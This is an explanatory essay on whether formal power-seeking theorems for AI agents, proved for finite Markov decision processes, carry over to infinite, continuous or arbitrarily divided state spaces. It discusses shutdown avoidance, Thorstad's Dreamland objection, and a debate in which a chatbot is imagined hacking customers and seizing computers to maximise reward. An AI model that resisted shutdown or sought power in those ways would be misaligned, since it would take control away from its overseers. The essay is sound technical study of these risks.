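# Power-seeking claims in infinite, continuous and unboundedly large state spaces

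## What the finite theorems prove and where they need finiteness

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about the best course of action for an agent whose goal is unknown. They grew out of an argument in AI safety known as instrumental convergence. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final aim, so intelligent agents with very different goals would tend to pursue them. If this is right, an AI system may resist shutdown even though nobody gave it that goal.

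In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; NeurIPS 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues turned part of this argument into theorems. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep options open, and that a sufficiently patient agent tends to avoid shutdown. All of their environments have finitely many states, but many environments that people care about have infinitely many. For example, a robot's position varies continuously, and a bank balance has no fixed ceiling. Extending the conclusion to such environments requires knowing what the theorems prove and which steps of the proofs rely on finiteness.

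### An environment with eight states

The theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP models an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

Turner and colleagues illustrate their results with an MDP of eight states. From the start state, the agent can go left, go right, or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. Going left takes it to the entrance of a room, here called L0, and from there to L1 or L2. It can stay in L1 or move to L2, but from L2 it has to go back to L1. Going right takes it to another entrance, R0, and from there to R1 or R2. It can stay in either of these or move between them. It can't return to the start from either room.

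A state in which the agent can stay forever is a one-state loop (a "1-cycle" in the papers). L1, R1, R2 and shutdown are all one-state loops. Shutdown is also a terminal state, because every action there leaves the agent where it is.

A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects that number at every step it spends there. A policy fixes which action to take in each state. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as the same reward now. The value of a policy is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

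The proofs work with an equivalent object, the visit distribution, which lists the discounted time a policy spends in each state from a given starting state. Each step t adds γ^t to the entry for the state the agent occupies, so the entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. The value of the policy is the sum of each entry times that state's reward. From shutdown there is only one such list, with all 10 units on shutdown. From L1 there are two: 10 units on L1 if the agent stays, or about 5.26 on L1 and 4.74 on L2 if it alternates. From R1 there are three, because the agent can also cross to R2 and stay there, which puts 1 unit on R1 and 9 on R2.

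The set of visit distributions available from a state depends only on the environment, not on the goal. Turner and colleagues use this set as their formal account of the agent's options. They discard options that can never be strictly best, such as alternating between R1 and R2, since staying in whichever has the higher reward is always at least as good. Alternating between L1 and L2 stays in the set because it is the only way to keep returning to L2.

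### POWER

To compare states, Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Write V*(s, γ) for the value of an optimal policy from state s. The obvious measure is the average of V* over a probability distribution of reward functions, but it has two defects. It includes the reward of s itself, over which the agent has no control, and it generally grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Their corrected measure, which they print in capitals, is

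POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward of s and the average runs over the reward functions.

Suppose that each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1. From shutdown, the expression inside the average reduces (after the scaling) to the reward of shutdown, whose mean is 1/2. From R1 the agent can settle wherever the reward is higher, so the expression reduces to the larger of two draws, whose mean is 2/3. The POWER of L1 is between these, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9, because an agent that prefers L2 can be there only every other step. No state can have more POWER than the average of the highest reward anywhere in the environment, and a state reaches this upper bound if the agent can get from it to every state in one step and stay there. With n states and uniform rewards, the bound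 is n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows.

However, the ranking depends on the distribution. If shutdown is certain to have reward 1 and every other state reward 0, then shutdown has POWER 1 and R1 has POWER 0. The claim that R1 is more powerful than shutdown can therefore only hold for a particular distribution or, in some sense, for most distributions.

Turner and colleagues also define the optimality probability of an action as the probability, over the distribution of reward functions, that some optimal policy takes it. The action more likely to be optimal doesn't always lead to the state with more POWER. In one small environment in their appendix, the action that leads to the state with more POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal with probability only 1/3, because for most reward functions that state is a detour. So the claim that agents seek POWER and the claim that power-seeking actions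 are usually optimal need separate proofs.

### Relabelings, orbits and "most"

A relabeling is a one-to-one rearrangement of the states. It changes which state gets which reward but leaves the environment unchanged. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions that relabelings can produce from it.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a simplified Pac-Man example with three final outcomes: being killed immediately by a ghost, reaching a cherry and reaching an apple. If death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, the orbit has six members, one for each way of assigning these values to the outcomes.

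| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |

Death is best in two rows, and one of the fruits is best in the other four. Survival is therefore best for two thirds of the starting function's orbit, even though the starting function itself ranks death first.

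Turner and colleagues define one option as better than another for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as favour the second. Members that favour neither do not count. The same definition applies to orbits of distributions, where a relabeling rearranges every reward function that the distribution can produce. If a distribution draws each state's reward independently from the same source, relabeling does not change it. Its orbit then has only one member, so any inequality that holds for most distributions holds for that one.

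This condition is demanding because it must hold in every orbit, however odd the starting function, but weak because a tie within an orbit is enough. In the eight-state environment, the reward functions that give 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest form an orbit of eight. Three make left strictly better than right, three make right strictly better than left, and two favour neither. The reward functions that give 1 to two states and 0 to the rest form an orbit of 28. With γ = 0.9, 10 of these favour right over left and 8 favour left over right. In seven of the remaining ten, a reward at shutdown makes shutdown the best move, and in the other three, left and right earn the same. Both orbits satisfy the definition, the first with a tie and the second by a margin of two functions.

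### The swap

The larger set of options always scores at least as high in this count. The proof swaps L0 with R0, L1 with R1 and L2 with R2. This turns every visit distribution available by going left into one available by going right, so the right room contains a copy of the left room. The left room doesn't contain a copy of the right room, because the right room offers a choice between settling in R1 and settling in R2, and the left room has no matching pair of options.

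Take any reward function R under which left is strictly better than right, and let R′ be the same function after the swap.

1. Right under R′ is worth at least as much as left under R, because the right room has a copy of every left-hand option and R′ has moved the rewards along with it.
2. Left under R is worth more than right under R, by assumption.
3. Right under R is worth at least as much as left under R′, because R′ gives the left room the rewards that R gave the right room, while the left room offers only part of the right room's options.

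So right is strictly better than left under R′. For example, suppose R gives 1 to L1 and L2 and 0 to every other state. At γ = 0.9, an agent in L1 can collect a discounted return of 10, and an agent in R1 can collect nothing. After the swap, an agent in R1 can collect 10 and an agent in L1 nothing.

The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so it matches the left-favouring members of an orbit with right-favouring members, a different one for each. Left-favouring members therefore cannot be the majority. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the larger set of options cannot lose. The same chain of inequalities, with averages in place of single values, proves the corresponding statement for POWER. Step 3 requires that swapping twice restores the original arrangement, so Turner and colleagues only allow relabelings in which each state either trades places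 with one other state or stays put.

The statements about actions have side conditions. The POWER statement requires that the agent cannot return to the start after going left, and the optimality statement requires that no other action at the start leads into either room. The example meets both conditions, and the result holds at every discount rate.

### One-state loops and shutdown

Exact copies are rare in practice, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, so they prove a further result for a fully patient agent, one that cares only about its average reward per step in the long run. For such an agent, only the share of time it eventually spends in each state matters. In the eight-state environment, six long-run patterns are possible from the start: settling in L1, R1, R2 or shutdown, or alternating within either room.

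If the agent can reach at least two one-state loops, then for any one of them, ending up elsewhere is optimal at least as often as ending up in that loop, for most reward functions in the orbit sense. If the agent can reach three or more loops, the reverse claim, that ending up in the chosen loop is optimal at least as often as ending up elsewhere for most reward functions, is false. The proof again uses a swap, between the chosen loop and another one.

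On its own, this result concerns where an agent ends up and does not rule out visits to other states on the way. A robot can idle in the middle of a room for a while, which is a one-state loop, and then move on. But shutdown is terminal, so an agent that ends up elsewhere never entered it. Turner and colleagues use this to conclude that policies with the highest average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

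Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which criticizes the use of these theorems in arguments about AI catastrophe, gives a numerical example in the same environment. Shutdown is worth 3, L1 and L2 are worth 2 each, R1 and R2 are worth 1 each, and everything else is worth 0. A patient agent shuts down. Swapping shutdown's value with that of a state in the right-hand room makes the agent go right, and swapping it with that of a state in the left-hand room makes the agent go left.

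With independent uniform rewards and a fully patient agent, a direct calculation gives a probability of about 47% that going right is optimal, 29% for left and 24% for shutdown. The swap argument shows only that the probability for shutdown is at most 50%. More loops elsewhere make shutdown less likely to be optimal, and Turner and Tadepalli strengthen the count accordingly, from "at least as many" members of an orbit to "at least n times as many".

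The result about loops holds at γ = 1. POWER varies continuously with the discount rate, so a strict advantage in POWER at γ = 1 persists when γ is slightly lower. Turner and colleagues left for future work the corresponding question about which actions are optimal near γ = 1.

### Where the proofs use finiteness

The definition of "most" compares the number of orbit members on each side. With n states, an orbit of reward functions has at most n! members (40,320 for eight states), so the two numbers can always be compared. With infinitely many states, an orbit can be infinite. The swap still matches every left-favouring reward function with a right-favouring one, but this no longer shows that the right-favouring side is at least half of the total. For example, doubling matches every whole number with an even number, although the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers. This means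 that "at least as many" can be true in both directions at once for infinite orbits.

Optimal policies also exist in these theorems because there are finitely many policies. Eight states with three actions each give 3^8 = 6,561 policies, and a finite list of values always has a maximum. Turner and colleagues also use finiteness to discard options that are never strictly best. For a given reward function, any options tied for best beat the next best by a positive margin, so one can adjust the rewards slightly without letting another option overtake them, and almost every small adjustment breaks the tie in favour of one of them. With infinitely many options, that margin can be zero, and the values may have a supremum (a least upper bound) that no policy reaches. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses finiteness in a different framework, where having finitely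 many pure strategies guarantees that an agent has a best lottery over outcomes.

To prove the strict claim, Turner and colleagues must show that the larger set of options sometimes wins outright, so that the vote is not always a draw. They do this by drawing each state's reward independently from the same continuous, bounded distribution. The possible reward functions then fill a small cube with one dimension per state, and every open region inside the cube has positive probability. Any option that is strictly best for some reward function is strictly best throughout such a region, so the extra option in the larger set wins with positive probability. They also use ordinary volume to show that two options tie exactly with probability zero, since the reward functions that produce a tie form a flat slice through the space. With infinitely many states, there is no finite-dimensional cube and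 no ordinary volume to use.

The strict claim also requires containment to hold in only one direction. In a finite environment, if the right room contains a copy of the left room with options to spare, the left room has too few options to contain a copy of the right one. In an infinite environment, each room can contain a copy of the other. For example, two endless corridors could consist of one-state loops, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on in the left corridor and 0, 1, 2 and so on in the right. Swapping loops with equal numbers puts a copy of the left corridor inside the right one, with loop 0 left over. Swapping each right-hand loop n with left-hand loop n + 1 puts a copy of the right corridor inside the left one, so the extra loop gives no advantage.

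The result about one-state loops also requires finitely many states. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, an agent that follows a fixed policy must eventually revisit a state and then repeat the same cycle. On an endless line of states, it can move to a new state at every step, and the share of time it spends in any particular state tends to zero. The limit at γ = 1 depends on finiteness too. Turner and colleagues show that the value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ whose degree is at most the number of states. Two different ratios of this kind can cross only finitely often, so the ranking of policies stops changing before γ reaches 1. An infinite state space gives no such bound on the degree.

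### Stated scope and attempts to extend it

Turner and colleagues define an MDP as having finite sets of states and actions, and they acknowledge that their results hold only for optimal policies in finite MDPs. They "expect the key conclusions to generalize" but give no argument for infinite state spaces in particular. They name partial observability, suboptimal policies and approximate symmetries as future work.

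In a footnote, Turner and colleagues qualify the word "most". Counting the members of an orbit gives each one equal weight (the counting measure), but people may in practice be more likely to specify some members than others. The theorem therefore gives a count, and turning that count into a probability requires a further assumption about how reward functions come about.

The later literature has the same limit. The online post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* lists the assumptions of the initial work and marks several as relaxed, including that the environment is deterministic and that the agent is infinitely farsighted, but it does not mark "finite and fully observable" as relaxed. Turner and Tadepalli drop optimal policies altogether and cover any decision-making procedure that can be redirected by changing its inputs, but their relabelings still permute a finite number of items.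 Thorstad's restatement is for finite MDPs and considers only distributions over finitely many reward functions. Tarsney replaces MDPs with decision trees and rewards with utilities over final outcomes, and assumes finitely many outcomes (at least three) and finitely many nodes in each tree.

The wider claims rest on the same finite results. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, which includes the theorems as a chapter, Turner (2022) predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. This prediction concerns an environment far larger than any in the examples, and the theorems do not show whether a finite MDP can model it.

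As of December 2026, there appears to be no published extension of the theorems to infinite or continuous state spaces. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) builds on them but studies a different question, whether an agent that does not seek power will still not seek it after its environment changes slightly. The closest attempt is a forum post, *Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power*, which aims to replace the count over an orbit with a probability over distributions of reward functions. This requires the set of distributions for which one state has more POWER than another to be measurable, meaning that it can be assigned a probability, and the post includes a proof that it is. The author then tries two simple probability distributions and describes that part as "unfruitful".

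## Deciding what counts as a separate state

The finite theorems rely on counting states, or ways of assigning rewards to states, so their results depend on which situations are treated as separate states. The same environment can be divided into states in many ways. For example, a robot that has stopped for good could be in a single "off" state, or in a different state for each position where it might have stopped. The theorems can lead to opposite conclusions under these two descriptions, even though the physics is the same.

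### Splitting a state

Turner and colleagues also apply their result about one-state loops to the full game of Pac-Man, in a position where going left means death by a ghost and the other directions lead to thousands of long-run outcomes. The result implies that patient agents tend not to go left. In an online post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Turner considers the objection that one could instead model this death as "5 googolplex different terminal states" that happen to look alike. (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.) Turner accepts that if there really were that many different deaths, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

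In the eight-state environment it takes only a few copies to change the verdict. Suppose that shutdown becomes several terminal states and that the agent can choose which one to enter. With a fully patient agent and rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a direct calculation gives these probabilities (rounded) that each action is optimal:

| Shutdown states | Left | Right | Shutdown |
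|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 47% | 24% |
| 2 | 23% | 38% | 38% |
| 3 | 19% | 32% | 49% |
| 10 | 8% | 15% | 76% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 97% |

The table assumes that the agent controls which copy it enters. If chance picks the copy, splitting has the opposite effect. The agent then gets the average reward of the copies, which approaches 1/2 as their number grows. Shutdown is best only if neither room offers more than 1/2, which has a probability of about 9%.

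The table also assumes that each copy has its own reward. If all the copies always have the same reward, the probability that shutdown is optimal stays at 24% no matter how many there are. So the extra states change this probability only because the calculation includes goals that value one way of being off over another.

### Dreamland

Thorstad uses this sensitivity to object to the theorems. Thorstad's Dreamland Problem replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states. The agent can move from any Dreamland state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. A large enough network contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorem implies that, for most reward functions, entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as going left or going right, at every discount rate. Thorstad suggests making each Dreamland state a harmless internal process,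 such as counting sheep.

In the eight-state environment, three Dreamland states are enough if the agent can also stay in each of them. One is the entrance and the other two match R1 and R2. The agent can stay in Dreamland's entrance but not in the entrance to the right-hand room. With independent uniform rewards, a Dreamland state then has a POWER of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for R1.

Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems have two possible replies, and that each creates a problem for them. They can accept the result and say that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remove, because designers could teach agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply but says it abandons the counting argument. If a large connected region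 can replace shutdown without much change in behaviour, it matters little that shutdown is a one-state loop. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the argument, Thorstad (2024) adds that defenders could not use most of the theorems' results in a discussion of how agents evaluate states.

Accepting the result solves less than it seems to. Dreamland has to contain a copy of everything the agent could do outside it. Three states are enough here because each room has only three, but a finite Dreamland could not match an infinite world. If Dreamland can also be infinite, matching becomes too easy. Suppose it consists of a dial that the agent can turn to any setting between 0 and 1. The dial's settings can be matched one-to-one with the positions in a room, but few people would conclude that a robot would be as content with the dial as with the room.

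The second reply is less of a concession than Thorstad suggests, because one can treat the Dreamland states as one state without doing the same to the states outside Dreamland. If the agent's possible goals depend on what happens in the outside world but not on which sheep it is counting, then Dreamland counts as one state and the outside world as many. The counting argument then works again, but it now relies on a premise about goals that the theorems do not supply.

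### Whether the agent's encoding settles the matter

Turner's own answer to the splitting objection is that people can't invent extra states at will. A trained policy takes in an observation and outputs an action, and its designers decide how to encode both. The observations might be camera images or Pac-Man screens, and the actions might be numbers from 1 to 10 sent to a robot's motors. If the next observation depends only on the current observation and the latest action, then the observations are the states of an MDP, and the encodings and the environment's dynamics fix the whole model.

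On this view, whether death is 5 googolplex states depends on the encoding, which anyone can check. The claim is false for Pac-Man, because a screen of 100,000 pixels with 256 possible colours each can show fewer than 10^241,000 different images, far short of a googolplex. The claim also implies that a designer could write reward functions that reward each of those deaths differently.

A commenter named Adam replied that this only moves the subjective choice to the encoding. If Pac-Man were encoded with only three states (the start, death by the ghost, and survival), going right would no longer be power-seeking. Adam thought that requiring good performance rules out such a crude model and requiring simplicity rules out absurdly detailed ones. The same actions would probably count as power-seeking under the reasonable models in between.

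Turner responded that the encoding is an empirical fact about the agent, and that to predict what agents will do, one should consider the environment and the encodings designers might supply, fix a distribution of reward functions for each encoding, and see what the theory predicts. Turner found it plausible that the choice of encoding makes little difference in practice, but did not claim this.

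For a system that already exists, Turner's reply rules out imaginary copies of states. But some of the designers' real choices still affect how many states there are. In the Pac-Man example, Turner and colleagues suppose that the "game over" screen shows the final configuration, so deaths in different places are different terminal states. If the programmers blanked the screen instead, all deaths would be the same state.

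The reply also depends on which parts of the world the model covers. Turner considers a breakdown of the computer running Pac-Man not worth modelling over the period of training, but interruptions from outside the game are what matter in a claim about shutdown. AI systems that nobody has built yet have no encoding to inspect, so Turner's procedure gives one prediction for each possible encoding, and combining them requires a judgement about which encodings are likely.

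A further difficulty is that a digital encoding of a continuous environment usually fails Turner's condition. Suppose a robot moves along a line in steps of 0.4 metres and its sensor rounds its position down to whole metres. Starting from 0, the robot is at 0.4 after one step, 0.8 after two and 1.2 after three, so the sensor reads 0, 0 and 1. When the reading is 0, the reading after another step forward may be 0 or 1, depending on how many steps the robot has already taken. The readings are therefore not the states of an MDP, and the encoding does not determine one.

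The modeller can use the true position as the state, which takes the model outside the finite theorems. The modeller can instead treat the robot as moving on a grid, but then the grid spacing is a free choice. A third option is to define the state as everything the robot has observed and done so far. This always yields an MDP, but the description of the state gets longer at every step.

### States that record the past

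Turner's post was partly a response to a commenter named Ofer, who gave the example of a student who blogs about every action but has no readers. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, the state graph changes completely, even though the world works as before. Two routes to the same place now end in different states because the blog entries differ. The graph becomes a tree, and if the same number of actions is available everywhere, every state has the same number of successors.

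The same thing happens if one adds a log of actions to the eight-state environment. Suppose the agent always has three buttons, some of which may do nothing, and the log records each press. After 20 steps there are 3^20 possible logs, about 3.5 billion. The log keeps growing even after shutdown, where pressing a button has no other effect, so the tree that starts at shutdown has the same shape as the tree that starts at either room.

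If every state in the tree draws its reward independently from the same distribution, then the best achievable reward has the same distribution from every state. If rewards are also bounded, the formula for POWER still makes sense on this infinite tree, and POWER is the same at every state. With uniform rewards and a discount rate below 1, symmetry gives each of the three starting actions a probability of 1/3 of being optimal. The tendency to avoid shutdown has disappeared, although the only change to the world is a record that has no effect on anything.

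### The exchange about the log

Ofer and Turner discussed this in the comments under Turner's post. Ofer's first example was a sales chatbot whose state is all the text that it and the customer have written. If the state includes messages that the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, then no message ever reduces the chatbot's options and POWER is constant.

Turner agreed and saw no problem, since optimal policies in that model have no particular tendencies. Ofer objected that a sufficiently capable chatbot might manipulate the customer and seize resources. Turner answered that nothing is more capable than an optimal policy, and that Ofer had switched from a model of text to a model of the whole world.

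Ofer then described such a world model. The state lists the coordinates of every atom in an Earth-like environment, the laws of physics determine what happens next, and the agent's chosen text appears somewhere in the environment at each step. Ofer stipulated that the text appears by magic, to avoid modelling a computer that is itself part of the world and might be turned off. Ofer argued that if the reward is the money the customer pays, an optimal policy might hack the customer, take over computers and stop people from interfering.

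Turner replied that this example concerns one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most of them. If each sequence of texts leads to a different state, the model has the same structure as one in which the agent writes strings in successive slots. Nothing that happens in the world can expand or restrict the agent's ability to write. Because the structure is the same, a claim about most reward functions must be true in both models or false in both, however they are described. It would be absurd to say that optimal agents tend to take over the world in the string-writing model, so the claim must also be false in the atom model.

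This argument is correct about unrestricted reward functions, and it shows that complexity and the presence of other people are not enough for a power-seeking result. The magic text is a strong assumption, though, because an agent whose text always appears can't be shut down and so has no shutdown to avoid.

Ofer's strongest point was that anyone can add an inert log to any environment, and it makes no sense for this to destroy the reasons for expecting instrumental convergence there. Turner replied that if a distribution that assigns rewards independently to the original states is carried over to the model with the log, every reward function it produces ignores the log, so the optimal actions stay the same. Instrumental convergence disappears only if one instead draws an independent reward for every combination of state and log.

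The fresh draw includes many strange goals. Turner pointed out that a reward function can give 1 if the log begins with a chosen sequence of actions and 0 otherwise, so any behaviour is optimal for some simple goal. Turner expected the goals that people actually give to agents to have more structure, so that instrumental convergence would still occur in practice. Ofer also wanted to weight reward functions by how likely they are to occur, probably with more weight on simple ones. The two agreed on the calculations but not on whether results about unrestricted goals in the enlarged model are evidence about instrumental convergence.

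They also disagreed about whether real environments contain such a log. Ofer suggested that a security camera in a robot's room would serve as one, if its recording is part of the state. Turner replied that the imagined log records the agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed, whereas a dead agent can't affect what a camera records, so the usual arguments for avoiding death apply with a camera.

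Suppose that after shutdown the world follows a single path, and each new state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1]. The POWER of shutdown is then 1/2. An agent that can still choose among three new states at every step has a POWER of at least 3/4, because always moving to the best of the three earns 3/4 on average. So the agent has a reason to stay on only if the log stops at shutdown.

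Ofer's more general condition was that the full action history can be inferred from every reachable state. Deterministic environments whose laws also run backwards meet it, because the present state fixes the past, unless several actions have the same effect and the state doesn't show which one the agent took. A shutdown that really cuts the agent off falls under this exception. Ofer also described a robot locked in a small box, which can still move but affects nothing outside. Its position in the box can continue to encode its past actions, so under a full physical description it counts as no less powerful than a free robot, even though for practical purposes it is effectively shut down. Turner called the camera example interesting and left the discussion soon afterwards.

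Ofer's box and Thorstad's Dreamland both give the agent a great many distinguishable states that hardly anyone would care about.

### Merging states that no goal distinguishes

To avoid arbitrary descriptions, a modeller can merge states that differ in no relevant respect. Computer scientists call this state abstraction, and its strictest form is bisimulation. The modeller first chooses a set of reward functions. Two states are equivalent if every function in the set gives them the same reward and each action leads from both, with the same probabilities, into the same groups of equivalent states. The modeller then treats each group as a single state.

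This rule gives the desired results in the earlier examples. If no reward function of interest depends on the log, the tree collapses back to the eight states. Copies of shutdown merge into one state, and so do the states of Dreamland if no reward function of interest distinguishes between its sheep. Adding inert detail to the description then doesn't change the verdict.

Which states merge depends on the chosen set of reward functions. If the set contains every reward function, no two states merge, because for any pair, some function gives 1 to one state and 0 to the other. If it contains only constant functions, all the states merge into one, since every action leads from the only group back to itself. The dynamics are the same in both cases, so they can't determine the right description on their own. Turner's position has a similar dependence, since Turner noted in the exchange that the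 encoding determines which reward functions one can express.

The set of reward functions must also suit the relabelings that the theorems use. With the log, relabeling the original eight states turns a reward function that ignores the log into another that ignores it, but relabeling the whole tree may produce one that depends on the log. If the theorem counts such functions, it brings back the distinctions that the modeller removed.

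On a continuous space, exact merging is often too strict to be useful. If the reward can vary smoothly with a robot's position, then for any two positions some reward function assigns them different rewards, so no positions merge. The modeller can instead merge positions whose rewards differ by less than some tolerance. Suppose rewards change by at most 1 per metre along a 10-metre corridor. A tolerance of 0.1 allows pieces 10 centimetres long, which gives 100 states, and a tolerance of 0.01 gives 1,000. Shutdown is one state in both models, so the number of alternatives to it depends on the tolerance. The boundaries between the pieces are also arbitrary, because two points on either side of a boundary can be closer together than two points within a piece.

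State abstraction therefore does depend on the agent's goals. The modeller has to say which differences between states those goals could depend on, which requires much less than knowing which states the agent prefers. A claim about shutdown relies on the assumption that the agent's possible goals distinguish more finely between the things it could bring about while running than between the ways it could be off. This is plausible for a delivery robot whose designers reward it for where parcels end up. It would fail for an agent whose possible goals included detailed preferences about its own internal processes, and such an agent might well prefer Dreamland.

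## Checking that optimal policies and values exist

After defining the states, a modeller needs to check that the agent has an optimal policy. A finite MDP always has one, but an infinite MDP may not, and a claim about what optimal policies tend to do is then vacuous.

### A chain with no best place to stop

An agent starts in state 1 of an endless chain of states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state n it can stop, which takes it to a terminal state with a reward of 1 − 1/n at every step from then on, or it can go on to state n + 1 and receive no reward for that step. Stopping in state 2 gives a reward of 1/2 per step, stopping in state 10 gives 0.9, and stopping in state 100 gives 0.99.

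An agent that maximises its long-run average reward has no best policy here. The time it spends walking doesn't affect the average, so stopping at state n earns an average of 1 − 1/n, and stopping one state later always earns more. Never stopping earns 0. The supremum of the averages is 1, but no policy reaches it. Choosing the stopping point at random doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 1 is still below 1. *Infinite Horizon Average Cost MDPs*, a set of lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, compares this chain to minimising e^−x, which approaches 0 as x grows but never reaches it.

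Discounting puts a price on waiting. An agent that stops in state n enters the terminal state after n steps, so with a discount rate of 0.9 its return is proportional to 0.9^n × (1 − 1/n):

| Stop in state | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9^n × (1 − 1/n) | 0.405 | 0.486 | 0.492 | 0.472 | 0.443 |

The best stop is in state 4, so an optimal policy exists.

Existence can also depend on which policies the modeller allows. Xia, Guo and Cao (2020), in *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes*, discuss a version from Puterman's 1994 textbook in which the agent in state n can wait for a reward of 1 − 1/n per step or move to the next state for no reward. If it waits once in state 1, twice in state 2, three times in state 3 and so on, its average reward tends to 1, because the moves become rarer. This policy is optimal, but it has to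 keep count of how long it has waited. A policy that takes a fixed action in each state either waits somewhere forever or never waits, so it earns less than 1. Turner and colleagues consider only policies of this fixed kind. A finite MDP always has an optimal policy of this kind, but in an infinite MDP the restriction can exclude every optimal policy.

Xia and colleagues trace the problem to a jump in the average reward. They treat two policies as close if the policies agree on a long initial stretch of states. "Wait in state 1,000" and "never wait" are close in this sense, but the first has an average reward of 0.999 and the second has 0. If walking also gave a reward of 1 per step, the jump would disappear and never waiting would be optimal.

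### What becomes of optimality probability

The chain with average reward has no optimal policy, so in every state the optimality probability is 0 for both stopping and going on. It is then true that going on is optimal at least as often as stopping, but the reverse is also true.

If the terminal states stand for shutdown, the result that optimal policies choose shutdown with probability 0 is easy to misread, because they also choose to keep running with probability 0. This doesn't require specially chosen rewards. If there are infinitely many states and each reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, it can be that, with probability 1, no optimal policy exists.

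POWER depends less on whether an optimal policy exists, because its formula uses only the optimal value. If rewards are bounded, that value can be defined as the supremum of the values of all policies, even if no policy attains it.

### Accepting near-optimal policies

When no optimal policy exists, the usual fix is to accept any policy whose value is within some tolerance of the supremum. If the supremum is finite, such policies exist by definition. One can then ask how likely it is that some near-optimal policy takes a given action. The swap argument from the finite case still works where a suitable swap of states exists, because it compares values and its inequalities hold for suprema as well as maxima.

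Using a tolerance adds a free parameter. In the chain with average reward, every stop from state 10 onwards qualifies at a tolerance of 0.1, but only those from state 100 onwards qualify at 0.01. Stopping in state 50 therefore qualifies with probability 1 at a tolerance of 0.1 and probability 0 at 0.01.

With discounting, an agent can also shut down and still count as near-optimal. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and returns are multiplied by 1 − γ, so that they also lie between 0 and 1. Rewards from step t onwards then add at most γ^t to the return. At γ = 0.9, an agent can follow an optimal policy for 29 steps, shut down, and still be within 0.05 of the best possible return, because 0.9^29 is about 0.047. A claim that near-optimal agents avoid shutdown therefore has to require the agent to be within the tolerance from every state it reaches.

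Near-optimal policies may also need memory. In another example from IISc, the agent walks out along a chain, turns back, and collects a reward of 2 per step on the return. Each time it turns back it risks falling into a trap that gives no reward, and the risk is smaller further out. An agent that always turns back in the same state eventually falls into the trap, so its average reward is 0. If it goes one state further on every trip, the shrinking risks can leave it a 50% chance of never falling in. Its average reward is 1 if it never falls in and 0 otherwise, so its expected average is 1/2. No policy that depends only on the current state comes close to 1/2.

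### Conditions that guarantee an optimal policy

For discounted rewards, a standard set of conditions guarantees that an optimal policy exists on general state spaces. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2026) uses a version of these conditions for continuous decisions such as prices and order quantities.

| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
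|---|---|
| Each action set is compact (for numerical actions, closed and bounded) | If the actions are the numbers from 0 up to but excluding 1, and action a earns a, no action is best |
| Rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the action | If one adds action 1 but it earns 0, the set is compact and there is still no best action |
| Rewards are bounded | Ever larger and rarer prizes can approach a value that no action reaches |
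| Measurable selection: the best actions in different states fit together into a measurable policy | The probabilities of the agent's later states are undefined |

An example in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) shows why bounded rewards matter. In one version, action 1/n gives a reward of n with probability 1/n and 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is 2 − 1/n before discounting. Action 0 always gives 1. The action set is compact, and the transition probabilities approach those of action 0 as n grows, but no action is best.

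If each state has finitely many actions, the first two conditions hold automatically. This is why the chain has a best stop at a discount rate of 0.9.

Continuous actions cause a further difficulty even when an optimal policy exists. Wang and colleagues point out that if values vary continuously with the action, there is no gap between the best action and the next best. A robot's exact heading will usually have an optimality probability of 0, so a power-seeking claim has to concern a set of headings, such as all those that lead into the right-hand room. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case without continuity, in which the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1 and only 1/2 earns any reward. That action is optimal, but a policy that spreads its choices smoothly over the interval takes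 it with probability 0.

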